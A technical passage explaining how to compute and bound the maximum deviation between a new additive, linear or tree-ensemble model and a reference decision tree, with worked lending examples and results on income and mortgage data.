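The proof relies on the condition that D never shrinks as the two outputs move apart. For any input x in S, f(x) lies between g⁻¹(M₋) and g⁻¹(M₊) because g⁻¹ is increasing. If f(x) is at or above y₀, then g⁻¹(M₊) is at least as far above y₀, so its deviation is at least as large. If f(x) is below y₀, the same reasoning applies to g⁻¹(M₋). The larger of the deviations at these two extremes is therefore an upper bound, and it is the maximum because both extremes are outputs for inputs in S.

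Some reasonable-looking deviation functions break this condition. Suppose the lender sends an application to a loan officer whenever the two models differ by more than 0.5, and so sets D to zero for those cases. The worst remaining case may then lie between the two extremes, and a program that checks only the extremes will miss it.

Finding M₊ and M₋ is easy when S is a box. No input can have a sum larger than the total of the separate maxima of f₁, f₂ and so on. A box allows every combination of the values in its ranges, so it includes the input that takes the best value of every feature at once. Hence:

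max over x in S of s(x) = max of f₁ over S₁ + max of f₂ over S₂ + … + max of f_d over S_d

where S₁ to S_d are the ranges that the box allows for each feature. The same holds for the minimum. Since the overlap of a tree's leaf with a box is another box, the whole problem reduces to 2 × L₀ small optimizations, two for each leaf of the reference.

For the lending example, suppose the new model is additive, with these scores and a logistic link, so that the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)):

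| Feature | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +1 (up to 40%) | 0 (40 to 50%) | −1 (above 50%) |
| Income, in thousands | −1 (below 40) | 0 (40 to 100) | +2 (from 100) |

The reference tree has three leaves, which makes six optimizations:

| Leaf of the reference tree | Lowest sum | Highest sum | Range of f | Reference | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above 50% | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.119 to 0.731 | 0.1 | **0.631** |
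| Debt up to 50%, income below 40 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.269 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.231 |
| Debt up to 50%, income from 40 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.5 to 0.953 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The maximum deviation is about 0.631, for applicants with a debt ratio above 50% and an income of at least 100 thousand. The reference tree gives everyone with that much debt a low probability, however much they earn. The additive model adds 2 points for a high income regardless of debt, which more than makes up for the debt. The loan officers would have to decide which treatment is sensible.

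In this example, checking only the lowest and highest sums would miss a larger deviation under the lender's unusual D. In the leaf for debt ratios above 50%, the deviation is 0.019 at the lowest sum and counts as zero at the highest, where the gap exceeds 0.5. But an applicant with a middle income has a sum of −1 and a probability of 0.269, which is 0.169 away from the reference.

### The cost of each one-feature search

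The saving grows quickly with the number of features. With 46 yes-or-no features, an additive model has 92 scores to look up, compared with 70 trillion possible records. If C is a union of boxes around n data points, the program repeats the calculation for each overlap between a box and a leaf, at most n × L₀ times, and keeps the largest result.

The time needed for a single feature depends on the form of its function. For a categorical feature, the program tries each allowed value. For a straight line, it checks the two ends of the range. For a spline, a curve made by joining simple pieces, the time is proportional to the number of joints. In an explainable boosting machine, each function is a series of flat steps, and the program checks each once. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) analyses how hard additive models are to explain, treating the type of input and the type of one-feature function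 as separate dimensions.

The search is harder for a neural additive model, in which each f_j is a small neural network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, note that finding the exact minimum of such a network is usually infeasible. They narrow it down with a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output over a whole range of inputs. The verifier starts with a lower and an upper limit for the minimum and tests whether the output is always at or above their midpoint. If it is, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit; otherwise, it becomes the new upper limit. Ten tests shrink the interval about a thousandfold.

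The result is a pair of close bounds for each feature, and the errors add up across features. If a model has 20 features and the program computes each extreme to within 0.001, the extreme of the sum is accurate to within 0.02. This is nearly as good as an exact answer for most purposes. Plotting the curve at sample points, the usual way to read these models, is less reliable. Bassan and colleagues give an example in which a feature's score appears always positive at the sampled points, but the real curve dips low enough to reverse the prediction.

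### Linear models

If every f_j is linear, C can be any convex set, not just a box. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. The overlap of a convex set with a leaf is also convex, and standard software can efficiently maximize a linear function over it.

When S is a complete ball around a known input, there is even a formula. The largest possible rise in the sum above its value at the centre is the radius r times a measure of the size of the weights:

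- for a box (p = ∞), the sum of the absolute weights
- for a round ball (p = 2), the square root of the sum of the squared weights
- for a diamond (p = 1), the largest absolute weight

Suppose a logistic regression changes the log-odds of approval by −1 for each standard deviation of debt and +0.5 for each standard deviation of income. With r = 0.5, the log-odds can rise by up to 0.75 in the box, about 0.56 in the round ball and 0.5 in the diamond. If the edge of a leaf cuts through the ball, the formula is no longer exact and the program must use the general method.

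### Two additive models

The reference may be additive too, like the CHADS₂ score. If both models use the identity link, their difference is another additive model:

f(x) − f₀(x) = [f₁(x₁) − f₀₁(x₁)] + … + [f_d(x_d) − f₀_d(x_d)]

When both models are additive, D must depend only on this difference, so the program needs only the largest and smallest differences over C. If C is a box, the program can again work feature by feature.

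For two logistic models, this means measuring the deviation in log-odds, because the scores add up on that scale. The choice of scale can change the answer considerably. Suppose the lender's reference is now additive, with debt scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 and income scores of −1, 0 and +1 for the same ranges as the new model. The new model gives half a point more for a low debt ratio and one point more for a high income, so the log-odds differ most, by 1.5, for applicants with both. The new model gives these applicants a probability of 0.953 and the reference gives them 0.818, a difference of only 0.135.

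The largest gap in probability is 0.231, for applicants with a high income and a debt ratio above 50%. Searching one feature at a time cannot find it, because the worst value of one feature depends on the other. The gap is largest at high debt for applicants with a high income, but at low debt for those with a low income.

The answer in log-odds still limits the gap in probability. If the log-odds never differ by more than δ, the probabilities never differ by more than tanh(δ/4). Two models reach this limit when their log-odds are δ/2 and −δ/2. Here the limit is about 0.358, and the search found an applicant with a gap of 0.135, so the largest gap in probability is between 0.135 and 0.358. This is enough for a lender with a tolerance of 0.4, but a lender with a tolerance of 0.2 would need a better method to find out whether the models stay within it.

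Branch and bound can find the largest gap in probability between two logistic regressions. The gap is the difference between two S-shaped functions, each applied to a linear score, and *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) solves problems of this form. The method splits the range of scores into pieces and solves an easier, convex problem to find an upper bound for each piece. It discards any piece whose upper bound is below a value it has already found. The worst-case time is exponential, but comparing two logistic regressions involves only two S-shaped functions, so the method has just two ranges of scores to split. Wei and colleagues leave open which other conditions would make comparing two additive models tractable.

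### Oblique splits and sets that are not boxes

Wei and colleagues exclude oblique trees, whose tests combine features (for example, whether income in thousands is below four times the debt ratio). The reasoning behind Proposition 1 would still hold, since each leaf has a constant output, but the leaves would no longer be boxes. For numerical features, the program would need to solve a small linear optimization problem for each pair of leaves to check whether they overlap, which is slower than comparing limits but still practical.

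Additive models with curved functions are harder to maximize when S is not a box. The best value of one feature may be incompatible with the best value of another, so the sum of the separate maxima can exceed the true maximum. Such a set can come from an oblique reference tree, a round ball, or a rule that excludes impossible inputs. Udell and Boyd prove that the general problem is NP-hard even when S is convex. In their proof, the features must satisfy a set of linear equations, and each feature ranges from 0 to 1 with the score x(x − 1), which is zero at both ends and negative in between. The largest possible sum is zero exactly when the equations have a solution consisting only of zeros and ones, and deciding whether such a solution exists is known to be NP-hard.

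The difficulty comes from having many restrictions at once. For S-shaped functions, Udell and Boyd report a fast approximation whose error depends on the number of restrictions and on how far the functions are from being concave, not on the number of features. Wei and colleagues suggest another way to handle a few restrictions, by building C from small groups of features instead of single ones. To rule out the 18-year-old with 60 years of work experience, for example, a program could search age and experience together and keep every other feature separate. If each function has 32 steps, the pair has at most 1,024 combinations.

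When neither approach is practical, the program can replace C with the smallest box that contains it. As with impossible inputs, the extra points can only raise the maximum, so the result is an upper bound. If C is a round ball, the bound gets looser as features are added. For example, a linear model with 100 equally weighted features can change ten times as much within the box as within the ball.

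### Interaction terms

Many models called additive, including the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, also contain terms for pairs of features. *InterpretML* (2019) lists automatic detection of such pairs as one of the improvements that explainable boosting machines make on older additive models. Pair terms can improve accuracy, but *BAM* (2026) notes that they also make a model harder to interpret intuitively. Wei and colleagues switched them off in their experiments so that the models would be truly additive.

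The first half of the method survives, because Proposition 2 needs only the largest and smallest values of the sum. It is the feature-by-feature search that fails. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, give a small example with three yes-or-no features, in which one term combines features 1 and 2 and another combines features 2 and 3. Features 1 and 3 are fixed, and only feature 2 can change:

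| Feature 2 | Term for features 1 and 2 | Term for features 2 and 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is always 1. But a program that finds the extremes of each term separately lets feature 2 be 0 in one term and 1 in the other, so it calculates a range of −4 to 6. With a logistic link, the true probability is always 0.731, but the calculated range is 0.018 to 0.998. This range is valid because it contains the true value, but it is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

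Refaeli and colleagues restore exactness by merging terms that share a feature. In the example, all three features form one group, and the program searches combinations of their values. Features in different groups never appear in the same term, so the program can find each group's extremes separately and add them up. The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest group. With 32 steps per feature, a group of four has about a million combinations and a group of ten about 10¹⁵. If a model has a term for every pair of features, all the features form a single group and the method saves no computation.

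They look for the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction, and prove that this is as hard as it is for unrestricted neural networks once terms can combine features, even if only a fixed number at a time. Their experiments are still useful to a developer who wants a model that is easy to check. On nine data sets, they trained one model with a term for every pair of features and another whose terms formed only small groups. The restricted models were at least as accurate on seven of the nine. The largest drop in accuracy, on California house prices, was about 1.1 percentage points.

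## What the search found in income and lending data

Wei and colleagues tried their method on three public datasets. For Adult Income, a set of census records, the models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For US mortgage applications from 2018, they predict whether the lender approved the application. For 2.26 million loans from the online lender Lending Club, they predict whether the borrower repaid.

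### The models and their accuracy

For each data set, the team trained a decision tree with eight leaves as the reference. It compared this tree with other trees, logistic regressions and explainable boosting machines without pair terms. The deviation function was the absolute difference between the two models' predicted probabilities. The certification set consisted of boxes of radius r around the test records, which were not used in training. The radius ranged from 0 (the test records alone) to ∞ (the whole input space).

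The mortgage data needed the most preparation. The team kept complete applications for ordinary loans to buy a single-family main home. It removed the demographic columns because the law forbids lenders from basing decisions explicitly on them. It also removed any columns that lenders fill in only after deciding. It then took a 10% sample and set aside a fifth of the sample for testing.

Lenders had approved nearly 93% of these applications, so a model that approved everyone would be about 93% accurate. The team therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on approved applications and the accuracy on denied ones. A model that approved everyone would score only 50% on this measure.

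The table shows Wei and colleagues' results for the test records, with the AUC in brackets where they report it. The mortgage row shows balanced accuracy, and its logistic regression is the best of ten.

| Data set | Reference tree | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 85.0% | 84.8% (0.900) | 86.2% (0.915) |
| US mortgages | 70.9% (0.750) | 67.6% (0.752) | 72.0% (0.798) |
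| Lending Club | 79.8% (0.689) | 80.0% (0.702) | 79.8% (0.703) |

The new models are at best slightly more accurate than the references, and the logistic regressions for Adult Income and mortgages are less accurate than their references. The Lending Club tree is no more accurate than always predicting repayment, although it ranks borrowers better than chance, as measured by AUC.

### A dip in the capital-loss curve

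On Adult Income, the team compared the reference tree with an explainable boosting machine that had eight bins per numerical feature. The boosting machine learns one score per bin, so more bins give a finer curve. For most values of r, the two models differed most on married, well-educated people with large capital gains. The tree gives everyone in this group a 0.996 probability of a high income, so the worst case is the person in the group whom the boosting machine scores lowest.

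Because that score is a sum, the program can also calculate how much each feature contributes to it. Capital loss, the amount a person lost selling investments, contributed most on average. The table shows three features of the worst case at several radii. Most entries are ranges because every value on a flat step of a curve has the same score.

| Radius r | Capital loss (dollars) | Age | Working hours per week |
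|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 78 | 23.3 to 23.5 | 4.5 to 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 78 | 28.8 to 29.5 | 30.6 to 31.5 |
| 0.8 | **1,598 to 1,759** | 20.1 to 23.5 | 30.1 to 31.5 |
| ∞ | **1,598 to 1,759** | 17 to 23.5 | 1 to 20.5 |

Most of the numerical features move towards an extreme as r grows, which is normal for curves that mainly rise or fall. Capital loss instead settles in the middle of its range, between $1,598 and $1,759, where the model's curve has an oddly low stretch. Wei and colleagues find this suspicious because people who report capital losses to offset their gains usually have high incomes.

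A careful reader could have noticed the dip in a plot of the curve. The search gives a reason to examine this curve first, but only if r is large enough. At radii up to 0.6, the worst case has almost no capital loss, so it would not draw attention to the dip.

Wei and colleagues call the dip a possible artifact and recommend further investigation. They do not report whether people with such losses in the census data had low incomes. If those people did, the dip would be a real pattern in the records, like the link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia data, and someone would still have to decide whether to keep it.

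### High debt and a preapproval request

For the mortgage data, Wei and colleagues suppose that experts have approved the reference tree and hope to improve on it with a 32-bin boosting machine. The applicants whose probability of approval under the boosting machine most exceeds the tree's all have a debt ratio above 52% and requested a preapproval, a lender's provisional answer to a buyer. The tree gives them a low probability because of their debt, while the boosting machine adds a large positive score for the request, whatever the debt ratio.

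This is the same kind of conflict as in the invented lending example, where the additive model added points for a high income regardless of debt. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's decision and continue to reject risky applicants, even those who have requested a preapproval.

That verdict is more convincing for some of the worst cases than for others. At r = 0, the worst case is a real applicant with a debt ratio of 55% and no co-applicant, who wants to borrow 74% of the property's value. At r = 0.4, the worst-case applicant has a co-applicant and borrows less than a third of the value. A lender could probably recover such a small loan by selling the property, so approval is easier to defend. The choice of r can therefore affect which model looks right.

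### A leaf where the deviation looks like an improvement

The team also searched for applicants to whom the boosting machine gives a much lower probability than the tree. For radii up to 0.8, the worst cases all fall in one leaf, which contains the applicants left after the tree separates out several clearer groups. The tree gives everyone in this leaf a probability of 0.652.

| Radius r | Debt ratio | Loan as a share of property value | Property value | Income |
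|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 95% | $415,000 | $77,000 |
| 0.1 | 45.9 to 46.5% | 100 to 100.9% | $120,000 | Up to $28,500 |
| 0.4 | 52% | 100 to 100.9% | $120,000 | Up to $28,500 |

The applicant at r = 0 lives in California, while the one at r = 0.1 has "none" in the state column. The state cannot change within a box of radius below 1, so the search must have moved to the box around a different applicant. Because of such jumps, the worst case can change abruptly when r changes only a little.

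From r = 0 to r = 0.4, all four features move toward denial. The boosting machine's probability falls accordingly, while the tree's stays at 0.652. Wei and colleagues think an expert might welcome this deviation and use it to improve the reference.

### How the deviation changes with model size

On Adult Income, the maximum deviation from the eight-leaf reference was 0.114 for trees with nine or ten leaves, and it remained moderate up to 26 leaves. On the mortgage data, the maximum deviation was also small at ten leaves but rose quickly for larger trees.

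The low values for the smallest trees offer limited reassurance. The team used the software package scikit-learn, which grows a tree with a limited number of leaves by repeatedly adding the most useful split. A ten-leaf tree trained on the same records is therefore probably the reference tree with two more splits. A tree of the same size trained on different records could deviate much more.

For logistic regressions, the deviation grew with the sum of the absolute coefficients. This fits the formula for boxes, in which the log-odds can change by at most r times that sum. For explainable boosting machines, the number of bins made little difference. The maximum deviation depends on the highest and lowest points of each curve, and more bins don't necessarily make those points more extreme.

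The shape of a model's curves also affects how far it can deviate. On Lending Club, the boosting machines deviated much less than the logistic regressions. Wei and colleagues think this is because the boosting machines' curves are bounded, whereas a straight line keeps rising or falling as the feature increases. Debt ratios in these data go up to 999%, so a straight line can reach extreme values.

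### What the test records miss

For the logistic regressions and boosting machines, the maximum deviation was larger at every positive radius than on the test records alone. It jumped at r = 1, where categories such as the state can change. On the mortgage data, the boosting machine's deviation reached its maximum over the whole input space at this radius. Checking only the test records would have underestimated the worst case for both kinds of model.

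For single trees on Adult Income and the mortgage data, the maximum did not change with r, so some test record must have fallen in the pair of overlapping leaves with the largest gap. Checking only the test records would have given the correct maximum, but the developer would have needed the full calculation to confirm it.

### Comparison with accuracy and robust accuracy

A developer might accept a large deviation if it brought better predictions. Wei and colleagues compared deviation with accuracy on Adult Income, with r = 0.2. As the models became more complex, accuracy at first improved while the deviation grew moderately or not at all. Later, accuracy levelled off while the deviation kept growing. For example, a logistic regression whose absolute coefficients add up to 17.3 is 85.3% accurate, while one whose absolute coefficients add up to 79.1 can produce much more extreme outputs and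 is 85.2% accurate. The largest trees lost accuracy, which suggests that they had fitted noise in the training data.

The team also compared the maximum deviation with robust accuracy, a common measure of how well a model withstands small changes to its inputs. A test record counts towards robust accuracy only if the model correctly classifies every point in a small box around it. For additive models, the feature-by-feature search computes robust accuracy exactly. It finds the lowest score in the box if the true label is "high income", or the highest if the true label is "low income", and checks that this score still gives the correct label.

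With a radius of 0.1 for both measures, the results varied by type of model:

- For trees, robust accuracy held steady at first as the deviation increased, and then fell for trees with many leaves.
- For logistic regressions, the two rose together until the deviation passed about 0.94, after which robust accuracy stalled and declined.
- For boosting machines, robust accuracy fell as the number of bins increased, even though ordinary accuracy improved.

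Robust accuracy and maximum deviation need not agree. Robust accuracy is an average, so one severe failure among thousands of boxes hardly affects it, but the same failure could push the maximum deviation close to 1. Conversely, a model whose probabilities are close to 0.5 can change its label near many records while staying within a few hundredths of the reference.

### How much the case studies prove

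The numerical results for these models are fairly strong evidence about the calculation. They come from exact methods on real data, and they show that test records can understate a model's worst case. The evidence that the method makes anyone safer is much weaker. Wei and colleagues consulted no lenders or tax specialists about the worst cases, and they say only that an expert "might" reach each verdict. They also trained all three reference trees themselves, so no comparison uses a model that practitioners had come to trust through use.

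The team also did not measure any harm. In the mortgage data, the correct answer is the lender's 2018 decision, so the data don't show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Lending Club does record repayment, but the models were barely more accurate than the trivial rule on that data, if at all.

Some of the largest deviations occur for people with very unusual combinations of features. On Adult Income, one of the worst cases for a logistic regression over the whole input space is an unmarried 17-year-old with the lowest level of education, who works one hour a week and has large capital gains. The reference assigns people with such gains a 0.965 probability of a high income, while almost all of this person's other features lower the regression's prediction. Wei and colleagues suggest that neither model may deserve much trust in such cases, and that a system could abstain from making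 a prediction.

The researchers argue that the six most influential features never form an impossible combination in the Adult Income examples they list. The complete records do contain impossible combinations, such as a female husband, but the features involved contribute much less to the deviation. The researchers are less sure about Lending Club, where formulas link income, debt ratio, interest rate and instalments. The worst case for one logistic regression has a yearly income of $100 and a debt ratio of 999%, and it is unclear whether its other values are consistent with these. The 999 may be a placeholder, like the heart rates of zero in the pneumonia data.

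A more informative experiment, which the team did not try, would plant a known fault in a model and test whether the search leads an expert to it faster than plots or ordinary testing do. The team also reported no repeated training runs, explaining that it was assessing fixed models. That is reasonable for a guarantee about one model, but without repeated runs, general patterns such as the small effect of the number of bins are less certain. IBM did not release the code because it was proprietary, but the data are public and the paper lists the training settings, so another group could still rebuild the experiments.

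Little work by other groups appears to have applied or extended the maximum deviation so far, although some may exist. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) describes DeltaXplainer, a related but different method for comparing two models. The method labels a sample of inputs by whether the two models agree, trains a small decision tree to predict the label, and turns each branch that predicts disagreement into a rule. In the mortgage example, such a rule might be "debt ratio above 52% and preapproval requested".

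These rules describe whole regions of disagreement, which may help an expert more than one extreme applicant does. But they depend on the sample, so they can miss a rare region, and they do not bound how far apart the models' probabilities can be. A developer could use the rules to see where two models commonly disagree and the maximum deviation to see how large the disagreement can get.

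## Upper and lower bounds for tree ensembles

The exact method for two trees compares every pair of overlapping leaves. A tree ensemble has too many combinations of leaves for this, because its output depends on one leaf from every tree. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) gives the number of possible combinations as 2^(d·B) for B trees of depth d. For a hundred trees of depth 3, that is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

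Many of these combinations are impossible, for example when one leaf requires an income below 60 thousand and another requires at least 100 thousand. The paper's tool, VoTE, discards these and checks the rest. But the number left to check can still grow exponentially, as *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) points out. Their method produces an upper and a lower bound that move closer together the longer it runs. Wei and colleagues adapted this method to compute the maximum deviation.

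### Why many trees are hard

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that it is NP-hard even to decide whether an ensemble's output can ever be positive. Like the proof for rule lists, this one starts from a logical formula whose clauses each need at least one of three conditions to hold. Each clause becomes a small tree. With 13 clauses, each tree outputs −13 when all three of its conditions fail and +1 otherwise.

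An input that satisfies every clause gets a total of 13. If any clause fails, the total is at most −13 + 12 = −1. The total can therefore be positive only if some input satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard.

The maximum deviation is therefore hard to compute too. Suppose the reference always outputs −169, which is a lower bound on the sum of thirteen trees, and D is the absolute difference. The maximum deviation is then 182 if some input satisfies the formula and at most 168 if none does.

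Each tree in this proof has only four leaves and is easy to read. The difficulty comes from trees that link several features in different combinations. If every tree tests just one feature, a program can add up the trees for each feature to get a single curve, and the ensemble becomes an additive model. This is why an explainable boosting machine is easy to check even though it is built from many trees.

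A sum of short if-then rules can be as hard to analyze as a tree ensemble, because each tree in the proof is equivalent to a constant plus the rule "if all three conditions fail, subtract 14". Wei and colleagues convert such rule ensembles into tree ensembles and use the same method for both.

The time needed also depends on the number of features. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of features, it grows only polynomially with the number of trees and leaves. To see why, suppose a hundred trees contain 700 tests altogether. If the tests use two features, with 350 thresholds for each, they cut the input space into 351 × 351 = 123,201 cells, and the ensemble's output is constant within each cell. If they use 46 features, with about 15 thresholds for each, they create about 16⁴⁶ cells, which is more than 10⁵⁵.

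NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues noted that the problem might be easier for ensembles produced by ordinary training. They translated it into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One set of variables records which tests are true, and another records the active leaf in each tree. The constraints keep the tests consistent (an income below 40 thousand is also below 60 thousand) and allow exactly one active leaf per tree. They used this program to find the smallest change to an input that flips its label, and found the running times acceptable for common models.

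### Leaves as a graph

Chen and colleagues found a more specialized approach. Each leaf covers a box in the input space, and they draw a graph with a point for every leaf and a line between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a common region, so a clique with one leaf from each tree corresponds to one region of the input space, where the ensemble's output is constant.

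Wei and colleagues treat the reference tree as one more tree in the ensemble and add its leaves to the graph. Each full clique then has a single deviation, and the largest of these is the maximum deviation. If C is a union of boxes around known data points, the program must also check that all the leaves in a clique overlap the same box. Otherwise one leaf might overlap the box around one applicant while another leaf overlaps only the box around a different applicant.

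To avoid listing every clique, Chen and colleagues merge a few trees at a time. Suppose the lender averages its new tree from the earlier example with a second tree:

| Tree | Outputs |
|---|---|
| First | 0.45 if income is below 60; otherwise 0.6 if debt is above 40%, and 0.95 if not |
| Second | 0.2 if debt is above 50%; otherwise 0.8 if income is below 100, and 0.7 if not |

Seven of the nine pairs of leaves overlap, so merging the trees produces one tree with seven leaves. In a large ensemble, the program merges the trees in small groups and adds up the highest output from each group. The total is an upper bound on the ensemble's output, and it can be too high because the highest outputs in different groups may require different inputs. Merging the groups again tightens the bound, but the number of regions can grow exponentially.

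Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on the problem of how far an input to a single model can move before its label could change. Distance here is the largest change in any feature. The table compares their guaranteed distance with the exact one from the mixed-integer program, for boosted ensembles with ordinary training.

| Data set | Average time, exact | Average time, merging | Guaranteed distance as a share of the exact one |
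|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.012 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 99% |
| Forest cover | 355 seconds | 3.39 seconds | 79% |
| Handwritten digits | 367 seconds | 5.14 seconds | 100% |
| Web spam | 47.2 seconds | 0.404 seconds | 66% |
| Higgs boson | 68 minutes | 1.29 seconds | 79% |

Merging is much faster on the harder data sets and shortens the guaranteed distance by at most about a third. However, each of these searches covered only a small box around one input, so it did not have to consider most leaves. A search over the whole input space has to consider all of them.

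### Branch and bound

Devos and colleagues use branch and bound, as Udell and Boyd did for S-shaped functions. Here the program builds up a combination one leaf at a time and gives up on it as soon as it cannot contain the answer. For an ensemble and a reference tree, a standard version works as follows:

1. Start with a separate partial choice for each leaf of the reference tree that overlaps C.
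2. Calculate an upper bound for each partial choice. For every tree that has no leaf in it yet, look at the leaves that overlap everything chosen so far, and take the highest output and the lowest. The highest outputs give a ceiling for the ensemble's output, and the lowest give a floor. The bound is the larger of the deviations at the ceiling and the floor.
3. Take the partial choice with the largest bound, and extend it with each compatible leaf of the next tree. Calculate a bound for each extension.
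4. When a choice has a leaf from every tree, calculate its actual deviation and keep the largest one found so far. This is the lower bound on the maximum deviation.
5. Discard every partial choice whose bound is no larger than the lower bound.
6. Stop when no partial choices are left or time runs out.

At any point in the search, the upper bound on the maximum deviation is the larger of the lower bound and the largest bound among the remaining partial choices. It is valid because every completion of a partial choice gives an output between the floor and the ceiling. As with additive models, a deviation function that never shrinks as the outputs move apart reaches its maximum at the floor or the ceiling. The bound may be too high because the leaves that produce the ceiling need not overlap.

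The upper and lower bounds should be calculated separately. Wei and colleagues describe this step as choosing the leaf in each remaining tree that maximizes the deviation. But if D counts deviations in both directions, this could select high leaves from some trees and low leaves from others. Their effects would partly cancel, so the result might be smaller than the true maximum.

### The lending example

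The lender wants the maximum deviation of the averaged trees from its reference tree. The first step is to calculate a bound for each leaf of the reference:

| Leaf of the reference | Lowest average | Highest average | Upper bound on the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1: debt above 50% | (0.45 + 0.2)/2 = 0.325 | (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5: debt up to 50%, income below 40 | (0.45 + 0.8)/2 = 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
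| 0.9: debt up to 50%, income from 40 | (0.45 + 0.7)/2 = 0.575 | (0.95 + 0.8)/2 = 0.875 | **0.325** |

The first upper bound is therefore 0.325. It comes from two leaves that cannot both apply, because the first tree's 0.45 leaf applies only to incomes below 60 thousand and the second tree's 0.7 leaf only to incomes of at least 100 thousand. The program has not yet ruled out this pair because it has only compared each leaf with the reference leaf.

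Next, it extends the 0.9 leaf with each leaf of the first tree. With the 0.45 leaf, the only compatible output from the second tree is 0.8, so the bound falls to 0.275. The bound is 0.25 with the 0.6 leaf and 0.075 with the 0.95 leaf. The largest remaining bound is now 0.3, for the reference's 0.1 leaf.

The program extends that leaf with the first tree's 0.6 and then with the second tree's 0.2. The completed choice has an average of 0.4 and a deviation of 0.3. The lower bound is now 0.3 as well, so the program can discard everything else and stop.

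The maximum deviation is exactly 0.3 and occurs for applicants with a debt ratio above 50% and an income of at least 60 thousand. Eight of the 27 combinations of leaves are possible, and the program had to complete only one of them.

Wei and colleagues' pseudocode calculates the upper bound differently. It keeps the largest bound it has encountered, so in this example it would finish with 0.325. If time ran out when it had examined only the reference's 0.5 leaf, it would report an upper bound of 0.125, well below the true maximum. This may just be a mistake in the write-up. The pseudocode also starts with the largest tree, although the text says to start with the smallest. The code is not public, so outsiders cannot check which version produced the published results.

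### Getting useful bounds early

If the program always extends the choice with the largest bound, it may take a long time to complete one, because bounds tend to fall as a choice gains leaves and the program keeps returning to short choices. It has no lower bound until it completes a choice. Devos and colleagues therefore multiply the estimate for the remaining trees by a number between 0 and 1, which favours longer choices. The program completes some choices quickly and then gradually raises the number towards 1. It calculates the upper bound from the unreduced estimates.

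The tests used 2,160 random problems for each of four data sets, with ensembles of 25 to 500 trees and depths of 3 to 8. Each problem was to find the highest output of one ensemble within some range of inputs, with a limit of 30 seconds. On three data sets, the gap between the bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases. On the fourth, the Higgs boson data, this was true in 69% of cases. The upper bounds were always tighter than those from merging.

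A gap between the upper and lower bounds on a model's deviation can leave it unclear whether the model is safe. If the upper bound is 0.8 and the lower bound is 0.4, a lender with a tolerance of 0.9 can approve the model and one with a tolerance of 0.3 can reject it. A lender with a tolerance of 0.5 has to keep searching for tighter bounds.

The search can also account for rules that link features. Devos and colleagues let the user supply a test that rejects any partial choice containing no permitted inputs, so the program can discard all extensions of that choice at once. Such a test could exclude an 18-year-old with 60 years of work experience, which a simple box cannot do.

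In one demonstration, a boosted ensemble of 100 trees predicted how many views a YouTube video would get from the words in its title and description. The program searched for a few extra words that would raise the prediction as much as possible. For a video described with "epic" and "challenge", adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the predicted number of views by almost five orders of magnitude. Anyone who knows YouTube would be suspicious of that prediction, which the program found without anyone having to read the trees.

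### Results for random forests

Wei and colleagues ran their search on random forests for the same three data sets, with the eight-leaf trees as references. They stopped each run after two hours and used the best bounds available. The upper bound fell as the number of trees grew on Adult Income, but stayed near 0.7 on Lending Club. Wei and colleagues suggest that averaging more trees may make a forest smoother.

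The paper concludes that the maximum deviation does not increase with the number of trees, but a falling upper bound is not quite enough to show this. Suppose the upper bound is 0.9 for a small forest and 0.7 for a large one. The true values could still be 0.6 and 0.7, which would be an increase. To rule this out, the small forest would need a lower bound of at least 0.7. The result is still useful to a developer because the guarantee for the larger forest is stronger whatever the true values are.

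Adding trees to a forest should not increase its maximum deviation much. If D is the absolute difference, a forest's deviation on any input is at most the average of its trees' deviations on that input. The forest's maximum deviation is therefore at most the average of the trees' maximum deviations. In the lending example, the first tree deviates from the reference by up to 0.5 and the second by up to 0.3, so their average deviates by at most 0.4.

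This bound is looser than the true value of 0.3, but it needs only one exact two-tree calculation per tree, which is practical for very large forests. Boosted ensembles add their trees instead of averaging them, so their deviation can keep growing as training adds trees.

Good lower bounds were harder to find. Wei and colleagues report that the search had more trouble completing choices as the forests grew, because each choice needs a compatible leaf from every tree. A developer can partly get around this by running both models on known data points in C, since the deviation at any such point is a valid lower bound. However, these deviations may be far below the maximum.

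The paper also reports how often the search had to process every tree. Discarding partial choices saved more work for forests than for single trees, but on larger graphs the program spent more of its time calculating bounds. For the mortgage forests with five and ten trees, the deviation did not change as the boxes around the test records grew. On Adult Income, the upper bound was already high for small boxes and soon reached its value for the whole input space. The paper attributes this to the large number of test records.

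### When the reference is also an ensemble

Wei and colleagues assume that the reference is a single tree. This excludes one of their own examples, an online retailer that wants to compare a new ensemble with the one it already uses. The search needs only a small change to handle this case. Reversing the sign of every output in the reference ensemble and adding its trees to those of the new model gives one larger ensemble whose output is f(x) − f₀(x). The highest and lowest outputs of this ensemble are the largest deviations in each direction.

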